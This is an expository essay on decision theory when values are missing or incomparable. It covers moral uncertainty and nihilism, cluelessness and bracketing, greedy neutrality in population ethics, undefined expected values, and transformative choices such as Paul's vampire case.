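Judging by prospects gave a verdict on Hare's boxes because both boxes carry the same chances of the unranked prizes. Bales and colleagues showed that the verdict depends on these equal chances by replacing the coin with a die. If the die shows a six, skiing goes into the right-hand box and the beach into the left. Otherwise they go the other way round. The right-hand box still has the additional dollar, but it now offers a five in six chance of the beach, while the left-hand box offers a five in six chance of skiing. If completions put a dollar value on everything, the right-hand box's advantage is $1 plus two-thirds of the amount by which the beach is worth more than skiing. The right-hand box is ahead by $7.67 on a completion where the beach is worth $10 more, and behind by $5.67 on one where skiing is worth $10 more. Because the completions disagree,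 prospectism permits either box.

Bales and colleagues counted this against prospectism, because in the single-box game the chooser should still take the dollar however the die is weighted. A prospectist can fairly answer that the die has changed what she is choosing between, since she now has to decide how much she wants each holiday. But a small change in the odds can overturn the verdict. Suppose a slightly bent coin gives the right-hand box a 51% chance of skiing and a 49% chance of the beach. Its advantage is then $1 plus 2% of the amount by which skiing is worth more than the beach. If some completion makes the beach worth over $50 more than skiing, the right-hand box is no longer better on every completion. Completions could easily differ by that much about holidays.

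The same arithmetic applies to the project with success worth +10, failure worth −20, and a third outcome of unknown value x. The original plan has chances of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its expected value is 3 + 0.1x. Suppose a more careful plan prevents half the failures, making the chances 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its expected value is 6 + 0.1x, which is 3 higher whatever x is. The chooser can pick the careful plan without ranking the third outcome against anything, or even placing a bound on its value. However, the third outcome must be the same under both plans. If x only stands for "something else happens", the two plans could lead to different things, in which case the x terms would not cancel.

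Now suppose that a faster plan halves the chance of failure but doubles the chance of the third outcome, so that the chances are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Its expected value is 5 + 0.2x, which exceeds the original plan's by 2 + 0.1x, so the faster plan is better if x is above −20 and worse if x is below −20. The faster plan has an expected value of 3 and the original 2 on a completion where x is −10, but these become −5 and −2 where x is −50. If the chooser's completions fall on both sides of −20, the argument doesn't determine which plan is better.

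Decisions about whether to build a technology are usually like this. Building it may bring about an outcome that people can't rank against the present, and that outcome has little or no chance of happening if they don't build it. Choosing between two designs for something they will build anyway can come closer to Hare's boxes. So can deciding whether to build something that others will certainly build at the same time and in the same way. But the chances then have to match closely, so it isn't enough that someone else would probably have built it.

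The statewise view doesn't fill the gap, and its stronger form would give poor guidance. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of a small improvement and a 99% chance of a world that people can't rank against the present one. Building it might turn out better than not building it and can't turn out worse, since an unrankable world isn't a worse one. The stronger principle that Bales and colleagues suggested would therefore require people to build it. This in effect gives the unrankable world the same value as the present, even though that world is 99% likely. Prospectism permits people to build or to refrain, as long as some completions put the new world well above the present and others put it well below.

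## A moral theory that gives no values

A moral theory can have gaps, just as one person's preferences can. Suppose someone is 99% confident in utilitarianism, which values each outcome by adding up the wellbeing in it, and gives the other 1% to a theory that assigns no values at all. The usual example is nihilism, the view that nothing matters. If nihilism is true, no option is better than any other, and no two options are equally good.

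### Expected value across moral theories

Some philosophers treat moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts. The chooser takes each moral theory she finds at all credible and multiplies the value it assigns to an option by her confidence in the theory. She adds these products to get the option's expected value, then chooses the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule, which they call maximizing expected choiceworthiness, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

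One argument for vegetarianism compares two people. Julia is deciding whether to speed round a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing the road, but she should slow down anyway, because speeding would save her only a little time and might severely injure someone. Harry is deciding whether to eat meat, and he is 90% confident that animals don't matter morally. If eating meat has a value of 1 if he is right and −100 if he is wrong, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1, compared with 0 for a vegetarian meal, so he should avoid the meat. This calculation works only if both moral views measure value in the same unit, which philosophers dispute.

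Suppose the 99% utilitarian can help some strangers or do nothing. Under utilitarianism, helping has a value of 10 and doing nothing has a value of 0. Let x and y stand for whatever values belong in the nihilism column.

| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Nihilism (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | x | 9.9 + 0.01x |
| Do nothing | 0 | y | 0.01y |

Nihilism gives no values for x and y, and one per cent of an undefined quantity is undefined. So neither option has an expected value, and the rule can't recommend helping even though she is almost certain that helping is right. By the break-even test, she should help if x − y is above −990, but nihilism gives her no way to bound the difference. Greater confidence in utilitarianism doesn't solve the problem. If she thinks nihilism has only a one in a million chance of being true, the threshold falls to about −10 million, and she still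 can't say whether x − y is above it. Few people could reasonably be certain that nihilism is false, so the problem would affect nearly every choice.

### Assuming that something matters

Jacob Ross argued in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006) that a rational person may decide what to do on the assumption that nihilism is false. If nihilism gives her no reason to do anything, she loses nothing by acting on her other theories. In effect, she conditions on there being some value. She drops the nihilism column and divides the rest by 0.99, which gives 10 for helping and 0 for doing nothing. The division can't change the order of the options, because her confidence in nihilism is the same whichever one she picks.

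In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, MacAskill (2013) argued that the principle behind this conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to cyclic preferences. Roughly, the principle is that she should choose A over B if some theory favours A and no theory favours B. Suppose she divides her confidence equally between utilitarianism and a theory with gaps. Utilitarianism values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. The theory with gaps doesn't rank B against A or C, but it puts C ten points above A. She should then choose A over B and B over C, since only utilitarianism ranks those pairs. But she should choose C over A, because the theory with gaps favours C by 10 and utilitarianism favours A by only 2.

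Nihilism can't produce this cycle by itself, since it ranks nothing and she therefore drops it from every comparison. A defender of Ross could say that only theories that rank nothing should be dropped. But if someone then added a single exception to nihilism, such as that a world of constant agony is worse than an empty one, the theory would have to be included again, and its remaining gaps would make nearly every total undefined.

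Conditioning also works less well for outcomes than for theories, because a person's choice can change how likely an outcome is. Suppose a safe plan is certain to bring an outcome worth 9, while a risky plan has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of an outcome nobody can evaluate. If the chooser conditions on getting an outcome with a value, the risky plan has an expected value of 10 and ranks above the safe one. It would still rank higher if the chance of the unevaluable outcome were 99%.

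### Incomparability that spreads between theories

Nihilism is an extreme case of a more common problem, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord restate in terms of incomparability. They distinguish mild from radical forms. A mild view, such as Raz's about the lawyer and the clarinettist, allows trade-offs between different values in some cases but not others. They propose handling mild views with completions, much as prospectism does, and accept that options stay unranked where the completions disagree.

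A radical view allows no trade-offs between certain values. Suppose someone can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. She is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and gives the other 0.01% to a view on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. On that view, one option is at least as good as another only if it is worse for nobody.

| | Utilitarianism (99.99%) | No comparisons between people (0.01%) |
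|---|---|---|
| Save a hundred lives | 1,000,000 | Better than doing nothing |
| Prevent one headache | 1 | Better than doing nothing |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

She should obviously save the lives. But one way of completing the radical view gives preventing the headache a value of a trillion and saving the lives a value of 1. Preventing the headache then has an expected value of about 100 million, a hundred times that of saving the lives. Other completions give saving the lives the higher expected value, so the options come out unranked. MacAskill calls this infectious incomparability, because a tiny confidence in the radical view is enough to leave the options unranked, even though she is almost sure of a theory that ranks them.

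MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the calculation assumes too much comparability. If the radical view doesn't allow comparisons between different people's wellbeing, it is odd to assume that its completions share a unit with utilitarianism. When two theories have no common unit, they recommend rescaling them so that their values have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the values are. Utilitarianism's values for the three options then become approximately 1, 0 and 0. The completion that most favours the headache gives it 1 and the other two options approximately 0. So utilitarianism favours the lives by about 1, the radical view favours the headache by at most about 1, and the lives have the higher expected value by 0.9999 − 0.0001 = 0.9998.

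The rescaling bounds the unknown values, so the outcome depends on which theory she finds more credible. If she gave the radical view 60%, the lives would score 0.2 less than the headache on the completion that favours the headache and 1 more on the completion that favours the lives, so the incomparability would spread again. The repair is also less natural for nihilism than for the radical view. The radical view ranks some options, and a completion extends that ranking, whereas any values entered for nihilism contradict it.

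MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord report another objection, from Christian Tarsney. Suppose that on one theory only pleasure matters, while on another both pleasure and beauty matter but cannot be weighed against each other. Pleasure seems equally good on both theories, so it looks wrong to treat the theories as having no common unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord were not wholly convinced, but suggested that anyone who is could instead rescale pleasure and beauty within the second theory. That would make the two values comparable when making decisions, even though they are incomparable on the theory itself.

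### Entering zero

A simpler repair is to put 0 wherever a value is missing. In the case of the strangers, this gives 9.9 for helping and 0 for doing nothing. The answer is sensible, but it comes from replacing nihilism with a different theory, on which all options are equally good. Expected value can handle that theory because calling options equally good is a way of comparing them. As with the project's blank row, entering zero assigns a value, and that choice needs to be justified.

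The repair gives worse results when a theory values some options but not others. Suppose we have 99% credence in utilitarianism, which values A at 10 and B at 9, and 1% in a theory that values B at 500 and gives A no value. If we enter 0 for A, its total is 9.9 and B's is 8.91 + 5 = 13.91, so B wins. But the zero point of a theory's scale is arbitrary, so we can subtract 600 from all the second theory's values without changing its comparisons. B is then worth −100 on that theory. If we still enter 0 for A, B's total is 7.91 and A wins. Entering 0 is therefore not neutral, because it puts A 500 points below B on the original scale and 100 points above B on the new one.

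### Cancelling by ignorance

Assigning zero to an outcome can be reasonable if the outcome would have a value but the chooser doesn't know what it is. The argument is that the outcome is as likely to be good as bad, so the possibilities cancel. This argument doesn't work for a theory that assigns no values, because there are no positive and negative amounts to cancel.

Even when every outcome has a value, ignorance of an action's effects doesn't always justify treating them as balanced. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant effects. Driving to the shops might delay other people by a few seconds and so change which children they conceive, with enormous effects in later centuries. But for every way driving could make things better, there is an equally plausible way staying at home could, so it seems reasonable to treat the effects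 as balanced. She called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, the chooser has specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and doesn't know how to weigh them.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates complex cluelessness with an example from Andreas Mogensen. A donor can either pay for malaria nets, which will save a child's life, or grant a critically ill child's wish. Saving lives might increase the population, which could speed up economic development or use up natural resources. The donor cares about the child at risk of malaria, the child with the wish, and future people.

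| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with the wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%, and the total expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. The effect of the nets on that chance is so unclear that the donor can only give a range, here 20% to 80%. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but this report starts it at 20% so that the nets could be either better or worse than the wish for future people.) The total for the nets therefore ranges from 30 to −60. Nets are the better choice if the chance of running out with them is below 36%, and the wish is better above that.

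Ignorance doesn't settle which probability the donor should use, because two different choices could pass for an even-handed response to it. If the donor assumes that the nets don't affect the chance of running out, that chance stays at 30%, and the nets score 15 against the alternative's 6. If the donor takes the middle of the range instead, the chance is 50%, and the nets score −15 against 6.

Greaves suggested representing complex cluelessness with a set of probabilities, and Kollin and colleagues do the same. One option is better overall only if no probability in the set gives it a lower expected value than the other, and at least one gives it a higher expected value. The donor therefore can't rank the nets against the wish and may choose either. Many people find this hard to accept, because saving a child's life seems clearly better than granting a wish.

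### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues try to justify what they call bracketing, where the donor acts on the clear effects and sets the others aside. In their simpler version, bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers the beneficiaries one at a time. The nets are better for the child at risk of malaria, and the wish is better for the other child. For future people, the nets are better at some probabilities and worse at others, so the donor leaves them out. Counting only the two children, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

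This version can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose that only Ana, Ben and Cal are affected, and that the donor has no idea which of two states is true.

| | Ana | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, state 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, state 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, state 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, state 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The donor can't say which option is better for Ben or which is better for Cal, so leaves both out. A is slightly better for Ana, so bottom-up bracketing recommends A, although B has the higher total in both states. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing. Under this method, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the options' total benefits can be clearly compared. Here, the largest group is all three people, and B is better for them. When there are several such groups,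 the method recommends an option if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. In the charity case, the largest group is the two children, so the donor still buys the nets.

*Results*, which collects judges' comments from a competition for critiques of cluelessness, describes an entry that still defends the simpler version as a person-centred principle of preferring an act that is better for someone and worse for no one. On this defence, what can be said to each person takes priority over the total. That makes recommending A less strange, since B isn't clearly better for Ben or for Cal individually. But both would do better on average under B if the two states were equally likely, and the donor knows that one of them will gain 20.

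Both versions can also produce cycles, like the one MacAskill found in Ross's principle. In Kollin and colleagues' example, A is slightly better than B for one person, and B is slightly better than C. The effects on a second person are unclear in both comparisons, so the donor leaves that person out. But C is clearly much better than A for the second person, so C beats A overall.

A cycle can leave the donor worse off for no gain. Suppose the donor has A and can swap it for a slightly worse version, A−. If the donor refuses, they can next swap A for B, and if they refuse again, they can swap A for C. The donor would take C at the last step, so the middle step is really a choice between B and C, and the donor would choose B. The first step is therefore a choice between A− and B. A− is still slightly better than B for the first person, so the donor takes it, even though they could have kept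 A by refusing every swap.

Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the donor, before bracketing, rule out any plan that is clearly worse for everyone taken together than another available plan. C is clearly better overall than A−, and the donor can get C by refusing the first two swaps, so the donor rules out the plan to take A−. The donor then uses bracketing to choose between the remaining plans, which lead to B and C, and picks B. Kollin and colleagues admit that the donor therefore chooses B over A−, although bracketing ranks A− higher when the two are compared directly. They also suspect that their rule doesn't always recommend gathering information when it should.

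Another objection, from Brian Hedden, is that bracketing treats an unclear comparison as a tie. If the reasons about future people balanced exactly, a small benefit to a child would decide the matter. But they don't balance, so there is no tie for the small benefit to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because their proposal is that an unclear comparison provides no reason either way. Their position is consistent, but it needs more support than its attractive answers about malaria nets. When a donor compares two options, bottom-up bracketing leads to the same choice as counting the difference for everyone left out as zero. Its defenders can deny that they value the unclear effects at zero, since they offer a rule for choosing and make no claim about which option is better. But they still have to explain why the donor should choose as if the difference were zero.

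The verdict also depends on how the donor divides up the beneficiaries. Kollin and colleagues allow the units to be people, short periods of people's lives, or regions of space and time. Suppose the donor counts by region, and the future people who might run out of resources live in the same region as the child at risk of malaria. The nets' overall effect on that region is unclear, so the donor leaves out the whole region, including the child the nets would save. Only the child with the wish remains, so both versions of bracketing recommend the wish, even though the effects of the donation haven't changed.

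If bracketing is right, it challenges longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. People are usually more uncertain about distant effects than about near ones, so bracketing tends to leave the distant ones out. Greaves and MacAskill have argued that reasonable uncertainty isn't wide enough to justify leaving them out. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which spending on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues think they underestimate how often attempts to help could backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, for example, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon.

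Their theory is about unclear probabilities. They assume that each beneficiary's outcome has an exact value and leave uncertainty about those values for other work. One could extend bracketing to missing values, and the 99% utilitarian could then use it to leave out nihilism and help the strangers. But bracketing is useful only if something remains after the chooser leaves out the unclear part. If an outcome nobody can evaluate would affect everyone, there may be no clear comparison left.

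### Broome's greedy neutrality

Incomparability can also spread within a single theory. Many people think it is good to improve the lives of people who exist, but neither good nor bad to add new people whose lives would go reasonably well. John Broome called this the intuition of neutrality in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Suppose it applies to any life with total wellbeing between 0 and 100.

Calling the addition of a person neutral can't mean that the new world is exactly as good as the original. If it did, adding a person at 10 and adding the same person at 80 would produce equally good worlds, even though the person is much better off in the second and nobody else is worse off. So adding a person within the neutral range must make a world that is incommensurable with the original. Broome argued that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out a real harm, so that adding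 a person and harming someone else does not make the world worse overall.

| | Existing people's total | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Original world | 1,000 | Doesn't exist |
| Addition | 1,000 | 10 |
| Addition with harm | 950 | 80 |

The world with harm contains the same people as the world with only the addition. The new person gains 70 and the others lose 50, so the world with harm is better on a total view. If it were worse than the original, the world with only the addition would also be worse than the original. That contradicts neutrality, because the world with only the addition differs from the original only by a new person at 10. Therefore the world with harm isn't worse than the original, even though existing people have lost 50 and the only other change is supposed to be neutral.

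The same reasoning applies to human extinction. Suppose a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people alive, each of whom loses 40 units of wellbeing, for a total loss of 320 billion. It also prevents the births of 20 billion future people whose lives would have been worth 80 each. To compare this with survival, imagine a third world in which present people suffer the same loss but the 20 billion are born and have lives worth 100. This world only adds people within the neutral range to the extinction outcome, so by neutrality it isn't better than extinction. But it is better than survival, because the same people exist in both, and future people gain 400 billion while present people lose 320 billion. Extinction therefore can't be worse than survival, because it would then also be worse than the third world.

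If the catastrophe prevented only 10 billion such lives, their gain in the imagined world would be 200 billion, less than the loss to present people, and the argument would fail. So on this view, whether killing everyone makes the world worse can depend on there being few enough good lives still to come. Broome took greediness as a reason to reject the intuition of neutrality and argued instead for a single neutral level of wellbeing, though its exact position might be vague.

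Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), replied that we should expect greediness if we understand neutrality as incommensurability. On his account, an addition that is incommensurable with the original still counts for something, since it is reasonable to prefer that the new person exists and also reasonable to prefer that they don't. Someone who reasonably wants the new person to exist can accept some harm to others to bring that about. This explains the case with one new person well, but it is less comforting about extinction, because it implies that it is reasonable to accept 8 billion deaths in order to prevent good lives. A narrower range would help only up to a point. If the range ended at 85, extinction would still not be worse once it prevented more than 64 billion lives worth 80.

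Elliott Thornley sharpened Broome's complaint in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, published in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2022). He argued that on views with a neutral range, adding even a life that contains nothing good or bad can cancel goodness and badness. With a range of 0 to 100, for example, adding someone who never feels anything could cancel a benefit of 50 to existing people, so that the world would be no better. His alternative puts the imprecision in the exchange rates between different goods and bads, rather than in a range of wellbeing for whole lives. A life with nothing good or bad in it then has nothing for those rates to apply to, so adding it can't cancel anything.

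### When every outcome has a value but the sum has none

Filling every blank in the table doesn't guarantee an expected value, partly because some values may be infinite. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which the lie is worth 9.99. He gives 1% to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the expected value of lying is minus infinity. But he should also have a little confidence in a theory on which failing to save the people is infinitely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so its expected value is undefined. They know of no wholly satisfactory solution, but they point out that the problem isn't unique to moral theories, since it also arises for anyone who gives some probability to an infinitely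 good heaven.

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) shows that the expected-value sum can have no definite value even when every outcome has a finite value. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each gain or loss by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …. Added in this order, the series approaches 0.69. But if we take two gains for every loss, starting 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4, it approaches 1.04. Other orders can give any total, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one.

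Wilkinson argues that the real future may be like this. Suppose that humanity's descendants spread into separate clusters across space. As the universe expands, the clusters eventually become too far apart to affect one another, so extinction would require a separate disaster in each. If each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, civilization has some chance of lasting an extraordinarily long time, and some chance that life in it will be bad on average. The total value is certain to be finite, but enormous positive and negative totals are likely enough that the expected value is undefined. This is true even if good futures are more likely than bad ones. Doubting the model doesn't help either, because giving it any probability above zero leaves every option without an expected value.

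A chooser could avoid the problem by becoming sensitive to risk, so that each further unit of value counts for less when the total is already very large, whether good or bad. Wilkinson looks for a solution that doesn't require this sensitivity. His preferred method ignores equally unlikely extremes at the top and bottom of the range of outcomes, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the ignored portions shrink. If good and bad outcomes are symmetrical, the result is 0. An adjusted version compares two options directly by lining up their outcomes from worst to best, and it can rank options that change the probability of extinction.

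The method has two drawbacks. It violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and cutting the two ends unequally would give different answers. Wilkinson defends equal cuts because only they always put a symmetrical gamble's value at its midpoint. But in his problem every outcome has a numerical value, and the dispute is about how to add those values. No rule for adding could help the 99% utilitarian, because nihilism gives her no values to add.

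Under Wilkinson's method, if the future is more likely to be good than bad on this model, any increase in the probability that humanity survives is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now. He calls this result only suggestive, since there may be better models, or models for which his method can't rank the options at all. Bracketing would usually lead altruists to set the far future aside and buy malaria nets.

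## Becoming a vampire: choices that change our values

In the cases so far, the person who lives with the outcome has the same values as the person who chose it. In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul (2014) describes a choice that changes the chooser's values. Someone has one chance to become a vampire, painlessly and forever. Vampires are immortal, strong and fast, and in this case they drink only the blood of cows and chickens. All her friends, who used to have much the same views and interests as she does, have already become vampires. They say their lives now have a purpose they lacked before and that they would never go back, but they can't explain to a human what it is like.

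Paul argues that she can't make this choice rationally in the way people naturally want to, by comparing what the two lives would be like, because she can't know what being a vampire is like until she is one. Relying on her friends alone seems "awfully suspect", because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks many real decisions have the same structure, such as whether to have a first child, or whether someone deaf from birth should get an implant that would let him hear.

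### An unknown value and a changed value

The vampire case combines two problems that can occur separately. The person choosing cannot assign a value to becoming a vampire, and becoming one would change their values. In another of Paul's examples, a traveller in Thailand can have pineapple for breakfast, which she likes, or durian, which she has never tasted. Some people call durian the king of fruits, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. The traveller cannot assign a value to eating durian, but her values will not change if she eats it.

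Pettigrew (2018) describes the reverse case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Fernando can make a binding commitment to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He knows well enough what both options involve, but the choice is difficult because he values each option differently now than he will when he retires.

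| Choice | Does the chooser know what it will be like? | Will the chooser's values change? | Problem in the value column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durian | No | No | A blank |
| Pension | Yes | Yes | Two rival values |
| Vampire | No | Yes | Two rival values, at least one unknown |

Even if the vampires could show her exactly what their lives are like, she would still have to decide whether to judge those lives by human or vampire values.

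Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, identifies three assumptions behind Paul's argument that the outcome's value is unknown. The first is that values are real mental states that people consult when they deliberate. The second is that what an outcome is like to live through matters so much that other considerations can't settle the choice. The third is that the chooser has to discover the outcome's value by imagining it herself. Critics have attacked all three. One reply is that standard decision theory uses only a person's current preferences, so becoming a vampire is just a very uncertain choice. This reply also removes the conflict between rival values, but only by judging the outcome by the person's present values, and using that standard needs its own defence.

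### Decisions too big for decision theory

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised the problem of changed values before Paul did. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. In her view, some decisions are too small for the theory. To explain this, Oxford University Press (2021) gives the example of a shopper facing identical boxes of corn flakes, who should simply pick one. Other decisions are too big, because they change the core of who a person is and cannot be reversed.

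According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she thought that people make their most fundamental choices without appealing to reasons. People normally compare options by their values. If they are choosing which values to have, they can't appeal to those same values without arguing in a circle, and they may have no others to appeal to.

Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people can still choose *reasonably* by making the change less abrupt and easier to reverse. A couple might live together before they marry, for example. This has option value because they learn more before committing. But each step may also change their values a little, and a person can end up with no wish to leave a life that she would have rejected at the start, even though she still could. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't take this gradual approach, because the bite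 allows no trial period.

### Asking people who have changed

Paul accepts that testimony is useful but thinks it leaves out something the chooser needs. Her critics reply that people can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look inside even without knowing what the experience will be like.

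Sometimes the chooser can decide without assigning a value to the new life, because she knows enough about the old one. McKinnon's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is gender transition. Many trans people suffer severe depression before transitioning, and remaining as they are may be bad enough to make transition rational even if they can't know exactly what it will be like. In this break-even argument, the new life only has to be better than the old one, which sets a very low threshold.

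People may also be less ignorant than Paul supposes. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows something about parenthood. Paul can answer that parenthood would not be transformative for that person, but then fewer experiences count as transformative. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

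These replies are fairly convincing about the unknown value, but they do less to resolve the conflict between values. The mystery box seems safe because we assume it gives people something they already consider good. But people would report the same enthusiasm if the box instead made them love whatever was inside.

### Spreading probabilities over possible values

Pettigrew and several other philosophers treat the missing value as one more uncertain fact. Suppose Pettigrew is deciding whether to adopt a child and is certain that his application would succeed. He doesn't know how much he would value being a parent, but he can ask parents how much they value it. In his simplified example, the parents fall into three groups.

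| Value of being a parent | Share of parents | Product |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 30% | −3.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Expected value | | −0.8 |

If remaining childless is worth 0, he shouldn't apply.

Paul objects that this would be inauthentic, because Pettigrew would be letting statistics about other people determine a deeply personal decision. Pettigrew replies that he consults them as evidence about his own values. His reply seems right. Someone who copies the majority's moral opinions because they can't form their own is doing something different.

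Sarah Moss raises a more practical difficulty. A person belongs to many groups, and the figures for one may not hold for another. If a tenth of the parents in Pettigrew's example moved from −12 to 3, the expected value would rise to 0.7 and he should apply. So he needs to know whether he resembles parents in general or some happier subgroup. Moss concludes that his probabilities aren't knowledge and that he shouldn't base the decision on them. Pettigrew agrees that sparse statistics don't justify exact probabilities by themselves, but he denies that a rational decision requires knowledge. In his view, someone whose evidence supports a range of probabilities may act on any of them.

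However, the people who supplied these values were already parents. The calculation therefore estimates the missing value by the standard he would have as a parent, and he may value the same life differently now. The method also requires people who have already been through the change, so the first person to become a vampire couldn't use it.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul argues that people should choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become. Someone might become a vampire because she values finding out what it is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. She can make this choice rationally, since she knows how much she values discovery, and authentically, since the desire is her own.

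Pettigrew objects that this doesn't change what she is choosing. The only way to discover what durian tastes like is to eat it, so the two descriptions refer to the same outcome. If its taste mattered to her before, it still matters. If the discovery is worth 2 and the experience itself is worth an unknown amount x, choosing durian is worth 2 + x, and focusing on the discovery doesn't remove x. Paul herself argues that an unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the chooser does know, and Villiger notes that Paul gives no reason why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery.

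Discovering what durian tastes like is a good enough reason to try it, because the worst likely result is an unpleasant meal. The chooser can therefore place a lower bound on the value of the outcome, which she can't do for an eternity as a vampire. Discovery also doesn't help her choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a monastery, if she is equally curious about both. Curiosity can also be a poor motive when the choice affects other people. A child would have reason to complain if its parents had wanted it mainly to find out what parenthood was like.

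### Aspiration

Agnes Callard offers a different account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person can rationally work towards values she has not yet acquired. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet appreciate what connoisseurs appreciate, but she has a vague idea that there is something in wine worth learning to enjoy. Her idea gradually becomes clearer as she takes a class and pays attention to what she drinks. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and aim at a good she only partly grasps.

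Unlike curiosity, aspiration gives the chooser a reason to prefer one new life to another. It also fits many real decisions better than Paul's story. Callard points out that future parents often spend a long time thinking and learning about parenthood, so the decision is only one step in a longer change.

But aspiration can end in disappointment. The student can stop if she finds less in wine than she hoped, whereas someone who hopes that vampires have a deeper understanding of life can't test that hope a little at a time. Her proleptic reason might explain why the choice appeals to her, but it doesn't determine how much she should risk on being right.

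### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes handling the conflict between values by treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, using its own probabilities but a weighted average of all the selves' values.

Suppose someone can stay as she is or change, and only two selves matter.

| | Present self's value | Changed self's value |
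|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 1 |
| Change | 2 | 9 |

If the present self has a fixed weight w and the changed self has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

Stay: 5w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 4w

Change: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

Changing scores higher than staying if the present self's weight, w, is less than 8/11, or about 73%. With equal weights, changing scores 5.5 and staying scores 3. If the present self has 80% of the weight, changing scores 3.4 and staying scores 4.2.

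These totals include the value her changed self would place on staying, although that self will never exist if she stays. Pettigrew's rule includes only the selves who would exist under each option. If she stays, and her later self still values staying at 5, the total for staying is 5 whatever the weights. The total for changing is still 9 − 7w, which is higher than 5 only if w is below 4/7, or about 57%.

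Pettigrew defends this feature with an example about dessert. In one option, he gets lemon sorbet and a pill that would make him love sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. In the other, he gets the ice cream and a pill that would make him hate both, though the ice cream slightly less. The first option is obviously better, even though he would prefer ice cream to sorbet after taking either pill, because what matters is how much he would enjoy the dessert he gets.

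Both ways of counting require a common scale for the two selves. If we double the changed self's values to 2 and 18, the threshold under fixed weights rises from 8/11 to 16/19. If we subtract 4 from both of the changed self's original values, the fixed-weight threshold stays the same. But under Pettigrew's rule, changing then scores 5 − 3w, so staying wins whenever the present self has any weight. His rule therefore needs a common zero point as well as a common unit. He proposes a way of matching the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul doubts such comparisons are possible. She also objects that he treats a person's future selves as other people.

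Even with a common scale, someone has to decide how much weight to give each self. Pettigrew thinks that rationality imposes very few limits on these weights. It doesn't require them to be equal, for example, because equal weights could leave a person feeling that her decisions were not her own. Drawing on Derek Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, either by shared memories and beliefs or by shared values.

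A past self's sacrifices may also be a reason to give that self's preferences some weight. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with friends both to practise and to study. She studied because she doubted that music would pay much and wanted other skills to live on. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became devoted to physics. Her earlier efforts won her a university place, and Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what she wanted when she made them.

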